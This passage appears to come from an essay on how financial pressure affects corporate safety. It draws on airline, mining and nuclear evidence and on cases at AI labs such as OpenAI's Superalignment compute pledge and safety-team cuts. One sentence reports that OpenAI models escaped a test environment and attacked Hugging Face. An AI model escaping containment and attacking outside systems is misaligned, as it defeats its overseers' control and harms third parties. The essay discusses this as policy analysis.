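| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 90% | $10 billion | $100 billion |

A lab worth $1 trillion would spend far more on safety than the small company, but if its models could cause $10 trillion of harm, it would still spend no more than a tenth of what reducing the risk is worth. In the decision rule set out earlier, B can't exceed what the owners have to lose. Most of a lab's value comes from future profits, which a disaster could wipe out before the victims collected anything. The owners would have the same incentive, since they would lose the company either way, but the victims would receive much less than the company had been worth.

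The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell shows that this gives it a stronger incentive to take care. If courts regarded the $15 million measure as proper care, the company could avoid liability by adopting it. It would adopt the measure, because doing so would save it 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million. But the rule depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which would be hard to determine for a frontier lab while experts disagree about which precautions work. The rule also leaves too many companies in a dangerous business, because those that take proper care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen.

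### Airlines with nothing left to lose

Risk-shifting predicts that safety will get worse once a company's debts exceed its assets, when the owners' stake is already gone. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) tested this on Canadian airlines in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*. They argue that debt can improve safety by making investment more efficient, but can also worsen it by creating moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear the losses. They found that the investment effect was stronger at financially healthy airlines, and moral hazard was stronger at those in financial difficulty.

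*Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage's review of research on airline safety, describes a study by Dionne and colleagues that used quarterly data on 120 airlines from 1976 to 1987. Airlines with large debts and negative equity (debts worth more than assets) had worse safety than those with positive equity. Among the smaller airlines with positive equity, however, those with more debt were safer. The study measured negative equity in an earlier period than the accidents, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the financial trouble.

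This pattern helps to separate gambling from a lack of cash. If debt harmed safety only by draining money through interest payments, more debt should have made airlines less safe at every level of debt, and it didn't. It doesn't separate them fully, because an airline with negative equity is probably short of cash too. Among smaller airlines, those with higher profit margins had more accidents, the opposite of what Rose found in the United States. Skimping on maintenance could explain this, since it raises profits in the short run, and the smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance did have fewer accidents.

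Savage gives two reasons an airline near bankruptcy might spend less on preventing crashes. It could use bankruptcy to escape the cost of a later crash, or it may hope that the savings will keep it operating until business improves.

### Airlines close to their profit targets

Peter Madsen, a management scholar at BYU, found however that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were very close to its profit target, according to the university. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 recorded accidents, which ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from the target, in either direction. The pattern held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents.

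Airlines that did much worse than their profit targets were among the safest. This need not contradict the theory, because an airline can miss its target badly and still be far from bankruptcy. If its profits fall from $500 million to $100 million, its owners still have a valuable company to protect. Madsen's result concerns how people behave when a goal is almost within reach, which is closer to what Caskey and Ozel found at companies that just met analysts' forecasts. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, and thinks that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it.

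A peak at the target may also be part of the reason why Rose and the Canadian study reached opposite results on margins. A researcher who fits a straight line to such data will find that higher profits go with fewer accidents if most of the airlines are above their targets, and with more accidents if most are below. However, Savage cites a later study of 30 American airlines, covering 1980 to 2002, that agreed closely with Rose. The straight-line pattern therefore appears in years that overlap with Madsen's data, and neither result rules out the other. Madsen expects the same peak in industries such as mining and nuclear power but examined no data from them, so applying it to an AI lab with a revenue forecast just within reach is a guess.

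### Do safer companies last longer?

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace generally had lower odds of survival and shorter lives. This suggests that competition would not remove companies that take risks with safety without help from the law.

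*Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, from Fisher College of Business, reports that organisations with disabling injury claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. In these claims, a worker misses at least three days or may never fully recover. The researchers linked the claims to employment records, and chose severe injuries because employers find these harder to hide. They counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. Most of the team had expected safety to help survival by attracting and keeping good workers.

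Organisations that were already likely to survive benefited most from being unsafe. Among those with more than 100 employees, higher claims were associated with better survival until they cost just over $9 million in a quarter, which few would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to harm the survival of small, young or fast-growing ones. This is poor evidence that companies close to failure gamble, since the strongest organisations had the most to gain from neglecting safety. However, it suggests that neglecting safety doesn't always make a company less likely to survive, and may even help a large one.

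Busy workplaces may both have more injuries and stay in business longer. The researchers allowed for growth, staff turnover, output per worker and industry, but they had only indirect measures of some of these and could not identify how injuries and survival were connected. The result also fits poorly with Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate that injuries are costly for a company. Both could be right if the companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, which were larger and had public accounts, differ from the typical Oregon employer, or if cutting safety keeps a company open but makes it less valuable.

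### What happened when Texas required bonds

A government can make owners bear more of the cost of the harm their company causes by requiring a bond or liability insurance. With a bond, an outside firm promises to pay for damage or clean-up if the company doesn't. Companies that couldn't pay in full have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne.

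Texas tightened its rules for oil and gas drillers in 2001. Until then, a driller could avoid a full bond by pledging personal property or paying a fee of 3 percent of the bond's value, according to a Texas Legislature analysis of a later bill. The new law ended the use of personal property, raised the fee to 12.5 percent and scheduled the fee option to end in September 2004. The law favoured careful drillers because insurers consider a driller's safety record and ability to pay when setting prices, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

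The requirement reached each driller when it renewed its yearly licence, starting in March 2002. The state assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when to comply, and the economist Judson Boomhower could compare those already covered with those still waiting. Boomhower, in the online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, reports large effects on small drillers and little change among large ones:

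- In the year the rule took effect, 28.3 percent of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate went from 7.0 to 7.1 percent.
- Output at the smaller 80 percent of drillers fell by about 5 percent once the rule covered them.
- Drillers that left the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month between them. Afterwards the number was about 3.
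- The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent.

According to the American Economic Association's summary, small drillers also broke fewer water protection rules after the change, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from drillers with the worst records leaving the market, which shifted production to larger companies that followed the rules. This is what the judgment-proof theory predicts. Because renewal months were assigned, the evidence on output is stronger than a simple year-to-year comparison. The figures for wells and violations only compare earlier years with later ones, but the lack of change among large drillers makes a general improvement in the industry an unlikely explanation.

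According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rule argued that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price. Some of the drillers that left may have been careful but unable to afford one. The businesses were also tiny compared with AI companies. The smallest fifth took in less than about $27,000 a year, and the cost of an abandoned well is local and fairly predictable, so an insurer knows how to price it.

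### Which remedies could work for AI developers

Compulsory insurance would change the decision in the earlier example. If the company worth $1 billion had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million without the safety measure and $100 million with it. The company would therefore spend $15 million on the measure to save $100 million in premiums. Its owners would still ignore 90 percent of the possible harm, down from 99 percent without insurance.

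This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that insurance otherwise weakens the incentive to take care, because the premium stays the same whatever the company does and the policy pays for the accident. An insurer could check whether a lab tests its models before release, but would find it much harder to judge whether the tests would catch a dangerous ability or how much of the lab's computing goes to safety. Audited disclosures like those Lifland proposes would therefore make insurance more useful.

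When insurers can't observe how careful a company is, Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may work better than requiring insurance. A government could bar any company with less than, say, $50 billion in assets from training frontier models. This would keep out the developers with the least to lose, but it would also exclude careful small labs, and it would not change how the remaining labs behave.

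Shavell's earlier article lists other remedies. Courts could hold a lab's parent company or large investors liable as well, which helps if they have money at stake and some control over the lab. Criminal penalties could deter managers who have no assets left to lose. Governments could also regulate safety directly, as a few have begun to do. Regulators must then know which precautions to require.

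The main objection to insurance is that nobody can insure a catastrophe. Insurers have no past AI disasters from which to set a price, and a single event could produce claims on many policies at once. An insurer with $50 billion in capital could pay only a small part of a $1 trillion loss. The US Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required plant operators to carry insurance but capped their total liability. A cap makes a business insurable, but its owners still have no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

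In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this that combines compulsory insurance with extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If an AI system caused $10 million of harm in circumstances that carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, a court could add $100 million in damages. A company worth $1 billion could pay that, so it would have a reason to prevent the larger disaster. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never occurred, and the method would fail if the first serious accident were also the catastrophe.

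## Are companies safer in good times?

Good times give a company more money for safety and more future profit to lose in an accident. They also make each hour of production worth more, so stopping work to train staff or repair a machine costs more. In American metal mines, the cost of lost production outweighed the other two effects, and injuries rose when metal prices rose. But when utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to profit-seeking owners, the reactors produced much more electricity and their safety records did not get worse, probably because a safety failure can stop a reactor from earning anything.

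### Safety that costs money and safety that costs time

New safety equipment costs money, while training, rest breaks and maintenance take time away from production. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, build a model on this difference. When the price of a company's product rises, accidents change for three reasons:

change in accidents = harm from more production + harm from less training − benefit of better equipment

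When the price of a company's product rises, its finances improve, so it can borrow more cheaply and buy better equipment. But the company also produces more, which tires workers and may push production into more dangerous places, and it cuts training that would interrupt work. Theory alone cannot establish which effect on safety is larger. Extra cash without a price rise should only improve safety, because an hour of production is worth no more than before.

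Similarly, hiring safety researchers at an AI lab mostly takes money, while testing a model before release takes time. A boom could therefore lead a lab to employ more safety researchers but test each model more briefly.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

High profits can also improve safety by giving a company a reputation to protect. Customers often cannot judge how safe a product is when they buy it, so a company could secretly lower its standards and keep charging the same price. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) cites economic models of this problem, including those of Klein and Leffler (1981) and Shapiro (1983). In such models, a company can charge enough above its costs that it would rather keep its customers than cheat them.

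Suppose a trusted company earns a profit of π every year. If it cuts corners it saves s this year, but there is a chance q that customers find out and leave for good. Profits of π a year, starting next year, are worth π/r today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the company marks down future money. The company keeps its standards high if

q · π / r > s

The figures in this table are invented.

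| Case | Yearly profit ($ million) | Discount rate | Chance that customers find out | Expected loss ($ million) | Saving from cutting corners ($ million) | Cuts corners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 60 | No |
| Cuts are harder to see | 100 | 10% | 5% | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Cuts are harder to see, but profits are higher | 200 | 10% | 5% | 100 | 60 | No |
| The company may not survive | 100 | 20% | 10% | 50 | 60 | Yes |
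| One-year boom | 100 after this year | 10% | 10% | 100 | 120 | Yes |

Higher profits make a company more careful only if they last. A one-year boom adds nothing to later profits, but it doubles what the company would lose by stopping work, so the company cuts corners in its best year. A company that doubts it will survive cares less about later profits, which is another reason to expect companies close to failure to be less careful. If customers can't find out that a company cut corners, no amount of profit protects them. A lab that sells itself as safe therefore has this incentive to be careful only with the kinds of safety its customers can check.

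Real customers may also be more forgiving than those in the model. Stamolampros cites research in which a crash lowered an airline's share value by about 1 percent on average, and by about 2.5 percent when the airline seemed to be at fault. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, other airlines that flew DC-10s gained market share. If discovery cost the baseline company 2.5 percent of its future profits instead of all of them, its expected loss would be $2.5 million, far less than the $60 million it would save.

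### American mines when metal prices rise

Metal mines are a good place to test the effect of a boom because world markets set the price of metals. Charles and colleagues studied American mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's output of each of these metals except molybdenum, so a single mine has almost no influence on the price it receives. The researchers compared the yearly change in each mine's safety record with the change in the price of its metal, and allowed for trends that affected all mines.

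| Outcome at the mine | Change after a 1 percent rise in the price of its metal |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | 0.33% more |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | 0.15% more |
| Safety violations found in routine inspections | 0.13% more |
| Violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence | 0.05% more |

If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling the price would raise injuries per worker by about 11 percent. Longer hours cannot fully explain the increase, because the injury rate is already adjusted for hours worked. Prices in later quarters did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that prices and injuries just happened to follow similar trends.

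New staff explain part of the rise. Injuries increased about three times as much among workers with less than six months at the mine as among longer-serving workers, but they increased in both groups. Workers might also report more injuries when their jobs feel secure. However, severe injuries rose too, and the inspectors' findings do not depend on what workers report.

The same mines provide a test of the effect of money alone. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, and the price of silver rises. The gold mine may receive some of the extra cash, but an hour spent digging gold is worth no more than before. When the prices of an owner's other metals rose by 1 percent, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021 percent. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not mine had no such effect. Cohn and Wardlaw similarly found that injuries fell at oil producers' other workplaces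 when oil was expensive.

At the mines in this test, a rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries almost six times as much as an equal rise in the prices of its owner's other metals reduced them. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of each dollar, because nobody observed how much cash the owners passed on. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries increased about twice as much at mines that belonged to a larger group as at independent mines, though the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. This result fits the theory, because a mine in a group can already draw on its owner's cash, so a higher price does less to relieve a cash shortage.

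Coal mines show the same tradeoff between output and safety, but with safety rising as productivity falls. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, examined mines after a disaster elsewhere in their state. In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11 percent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower. The paper estimates that the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the added safety. Mines could evidently become much safer, but they did so with a large loss of output and after a highly visible disaster.

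### Injuries in booms and recessions

Recorded workplace injuries across whole economies also tend to rise in good times. *The business cycle and the incidence of workplace injuries* (Asfaw, Pana-Cryan and Rosa, 2011) found that, between 1976 and 2007, a 1 percent increase in US economic output was associated with a 1.6 percent increase in injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The pattern appeared in mining, construction and manufacturing, but not in agriculture or trade. The researchers list possible causes including tired or inexperienced workers, postponed maintenance and the return of old machines to service.

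Some of the pattern may come from workers' willingness to report injuries. A worker with a sore back who fears dismissal might keep quiet about it in a recession, when finding another job is hard. Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, tested this idea with data from 16 rich countries by separating deaths, which employers can hardly hide, from other accidents. Reported non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment was high, but fatal accidents did not. Changes in working hours and employment, which should matter if tired or new workers cause the extra accidents, had no effect. Boone and van Ours conclude that reported accidents fall in recessions because workers report fewer of them, and that workplaces do not become safer.

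Workers have some reason to fear reporting accidents. Using Austrian records that link workers to their employers, *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) found that people who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. It also found that workers reported fewer moderate accidents where dismissals seemed likely.

Other evidence makes it hard to attribute the whole cycle to reporting. *The impact of the business cycle on occupational injuries in the UK* (Davies, Jones and Nuñez, 2009) found that only minor injuries followed the national economy, as the reporting theory predicts. In its more detailed data, however, both minor and major injuries were related to how many people employers hired. *The Relationship Between the Unemployment Rate and Workplace Injuries* (Wunderly, 2021) also cites a Danish study in which both deaths and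 injuries fell when unemployment rose. Deaths are rare, so researchers can easily miss a moderate change in them.

The mining study is stronger evidence than these national comparisons on whether booms affect safety itself. It follows individual mines, the price changes it uses come from outside the mine, and it includes violations that inspectors saw directly. Its weakness is that it covers only one unusually dangerous industry, where producing more can mean digging in less stable ground.

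### Fuel prices and airline accidents

Expensive fuel reduces an airline's profits without making an extra flight more valuable, so it is more like a cash shortage than a downturn. Stamolampros compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at American commercial airlines between 1990 and 2014. A 10 percent rise in the fuel price was followed about three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and incidents, or roughly one more every two months across the industry. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded more accidents, but growth in industrial production had no clear effect.

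To find out why, Stamolampros looked at workplace safety violations and at employees' online reviews of their airlines. Violations per inspection rose after fuel became more expensive and helped explain the accidents, while employee satisfaction did not. This suggests that managers' decisions mattered more than unhappy staff, although the reviews covered fewer than seven years. Airlines might also respond to high fuel prices by carrying less reserve fuel, which leaves pilots fewer options when something goes wrong.

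The fuel result supports the view that financial pressure harms safety, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's operating costs, so a 10 percent rise in fuel prices adds 2 to 3 percent to costs. If that lowered profit margins by 2 to 3 percentage points, Rose's earlier estimate for American airlines would imply only 2 to 3 percent more accidents. Stamolampros also tried several delays between the price rise and its effect on safety, and the result appears only at three months.

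### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing changes at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept.

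Output at the sold plants rose by about 10 percentage points, according to work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) later confirmed the increase in a replication with more years of data. Hausman found that safety improved at the same time. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation.

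The improvement in safety is less certain than the rise in output. Such events are rare, so Hausman's estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safest conclusion is close to that of Hausman's 2011 working paper, that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Even this differs from the finding for mines, where higher output came with more injuries.

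Hausman's explanation is that reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner loses a lot of money when one stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. The owner loses $960,000 for each day it is shut, or about $29 million in a month. A $5 million repair that lowers the chance of a month-long shutdown by 20 percentage points would save nearly $6 million on average, so it pays for itself even if the owner doesn't care about public safety. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs has less reason to make the repair.

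This incentive applies only to failures that hurt the owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* reports that after the Fukushima disaster, American plant owners spent millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators that could prevent a meltdown and so save the plant, but nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to people outside after a meltdown had already destroyed the plant. The organisation campaigns on nuclear safety, but its account matches what we would expect from limited liability. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and had to assume that it falls when smaller failures do.

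### When prosperity has gone with more safety

Prosperity is most likely to improve safety where a failure stops the business from earning, because a shutdown automatically costs the owner more per day when business is good. A fixed fine matters less to a mine when metal prices are high, so Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might vary enforcement with demand.

The failure must also be visible. Nuclear operators cannot easily hide an emergency shutdown, and coal mines became safer after disasters that nobody could miss. A lab's model could help someone prepare a cyberattack without the lab, its customers or a regulator noticing, and the lab's sales would continue as before.

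Physical damage stops some dangerous plants, but others would keep running unless someone ordered them to close. Hausman therefore thinks the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants, and warns that the result may not hold for a plant whose owner expects to close it soon anyway. Similar powers over AI models could give a profitable lab a strong reason to take care. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so an order stopping all its sales for a month would have cost it about $2.7 billion in revenue. The same order would be a much weaker threat to a lab with few customers, even if its models were just as dangerous.

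## What have AI labs done when money or computing power ran short?

Technology companies have closed or shrunk several safety and ethics teams since 2022, but the shortage at OpenAI and Microsoft was of chips or time rather than cash. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

A shortage of chips can squeeze safety work much as a shortage of cash does, even at a lab with plenty of money. If a lab can rent as many chips as it wants for $2 an hour each, an hour of safety research on one chip costs it $2. If it can't get any more chips, and customers would pay $6 for that hour, using the chip for safety research means giving up $6 in revenue.

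### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The promise also covered work outside the new team, since OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

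The pledge did not specify how much computing power OpenAI would provide each year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team lists three readings that nobody ruled out: 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. These percentages refer to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept adding more.

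Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year when it made the pledge, and its capacity then grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025. The table shows the pledge as a share of the computing OpenAI would have had each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
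| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its pledge in the third year with about 1 percent of its computing power. The pledge was much smaller than a lasting commitment of 20 percent of its computing power to safety.

The team received far less computing power than it expected. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused. In December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

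According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. A first-year share that small would be consistent with the third reading, so the figure alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before any large final instalment would have been due.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, and planned to make their work part of its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites.

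OpenAI does not seem to have been short of cash. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in it by March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, and in December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety researchers. Chips were scarcer, but a chip shortage is only one possible reason for the refusals.

Another explanation is a fight among the company's leaders. Sutskever, then a board member, voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources say the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Five sources said access got worse after the fight. A sixth disagreed, saying the team had lacked computing power from the start, which would make the fight a smaller part of the explanation.

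OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the research itself. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. Leaders who doubted the team's work might have refused it chips even if the company had plenty. According to Palazzolo in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Leike complained of having too little say in the company as well as too few resources.

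Kahn's sources gave no figures for how often managers refused other teams' requests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was short of chips across the company or gave Superalignment lower priority than teams building new products.

### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* lists John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, among those who left later that year. These departures are weak evidence of a cut, because OpenAI may have wanted to keep these people. The field did not necessarily lose their work either, since Schulman went to Anthropic.

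OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in early 2026, when it closed its mission alignment team and moved all seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, so its closure probably ended little technical research.

OpenAI made a larger change in July, when it placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president of research and safety, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years. Such a merger might give safety researchers more chips and earlier access to new models, but it also gives them a boss who has to deliver stronger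 models on time.

The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies this and says it still has leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle these subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together.

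OpenAI may have been under financial pressure at the time. Earlier in 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its targets for revenue and user growth, and The Next Web put its computing commitments at $600 billion. OpenAI dismissed the report as clickbait. It presented the Preparedness changes as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public, which financially healthy companies also do. The changes also came weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident that serious could lead any company to reorganise its safety staff, so the timing is weak evidence that money drove the changes.

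### Anthropic's shortage of chips

Anthropic had plenty of cash in 2026 but could not supply all the computing power its customers wanted. There is no earlier figure to compare with its 6 percent safety share for one week of July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shortage reduced the share.

Anthropic's spending on computing for safety probably grew in absolute terms. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and the company's share filing, Anthropic spent on all computing at about 2.6 times the 2025 rate in the first half of 2026. Its spending on computing for safety therefore also rose, unless safety's share of the total fell by more than about 60 percent. A lab growing this fast can give safety researchers more chips every year and still refuse many of their requests.

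### Layoffs at Twitter and Meta

Twitter employed a well-known group that studied the harms of its algorithms, though it was not a frontier lab. Elon Musk took over the company in late October 2022 and laid off around half of its 7,500 employees within about a week. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*). He gave no details of the losses, but complained of a steep fall in revenue since the takeover.

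The cuts removed the whole team that checked Twitter's algorithms for bias, a team working on human rights, and another that made the service easier for people with disabilities to use. Research on harm therefore fared worse than the company as a whole. The front-line moderators, who deal with harmful posts, lost the fewest jobs of any group, according to Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety and integrity.

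Money may not have been the main reason for closing the algorithm team. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, later said in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023) that some people saw ethics work as part of a liberal political agenda, when it was really scientific research. An owner who saw it as political might have closed the team even in a profitable year.

Another explanation, suggested by Meta's layoffs, is that companies in trouble may cut research teams on any subject because the benefits of research are slow to arrive. In November 2022, Meta cut 11,000 jobs, 13 percent of its workforce, including an entire 50-person research team called Probability. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* describes the team's work on machine learning infrastructure, including statistical models and AI for designing chips, none of which was safety work.

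### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reports that the team peaked at about 30 members in 2020 and had about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce.

The saving was far too small to matter to Microsoft. Even at $500,000 each, seven employees would have cost $3.5 million a year, while the company had invested $11 billion in OpenAI. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, attributed the October cut to strong pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

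Microsoft had a lot to gain from moving quickly. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. This potential revenue raises d, the cost of losing time, in the decision rule set out earlier, but leaves c, the shadow cost of cash, unchanged.

Microsoft also lost less safety work than the team's closure suggests. Most of the people who left the team in October moved to other jobs at the company, and Montgomery said the work would continue inside product teams. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said its total investment in responsible AI was growing. But former team members said product designers often did not know how to apply those rules without the team's help.

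For example, the team had warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, could closely copy the work of living artists. It suggested blocking the artists' names as search terms. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched a test version without blocking the names, but Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

### Outside safety research after FTX failed

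The clearest sudden loss of money came when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it mostly affected researchers outside the labs. FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, though some of those grants may never have reached the researchers. It also estimates that three other large funders together gave about $80 million in all of 2023.

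The fund's staff announced their resignation in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues) on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They feared that many promised grants would go unpaid (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summarises a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money they expected, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to.

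The loss also affected researchers who had never dealt with FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate charitable fund, raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who helped run the fund, calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million left, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met the new standard.

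More people were also competing for the money. Applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Some of the increase may have come from researchers who had lost FTX money, but much of it came before FTX collapsed. The fund also paid for work on other subjects, such as forecasting, so the 28 percent does not measure the loss to AI safety alone.

Outside funding held up better than these figures might suggest. The three large funders gave about $81 million to AI safety in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, increased its giving from about $46 million to $64 million, which offset a fall at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The British government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. But ChatGPT came out the same month FTX failed, and the interest it created probably brought in replacement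 money that would not have come otherwise.

Like the cash shocks that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, FTX's failure was unrelated to the quality of the safety research it paid for, so it is the best evidence here that losing money reduces safety work. It does not show whether a company short of cash would protect safety work from cuts, because the Future Fund's grants for every other cause stopped as well.

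### Comparing the cases

| Case | What was scarce | What happened to safety work | What happened elsewhere | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Chips and management support | Far less computing than pledged; team closed and about 25 staff reassigned | No figures for other teams | Boardroom fight; doubts about the research |
| Twitter, 2022 | Cash, according to Musk | Algorithm ethics team closed; moderators lost the fewest jobs | About half of all staff laid off | New owner; politics |
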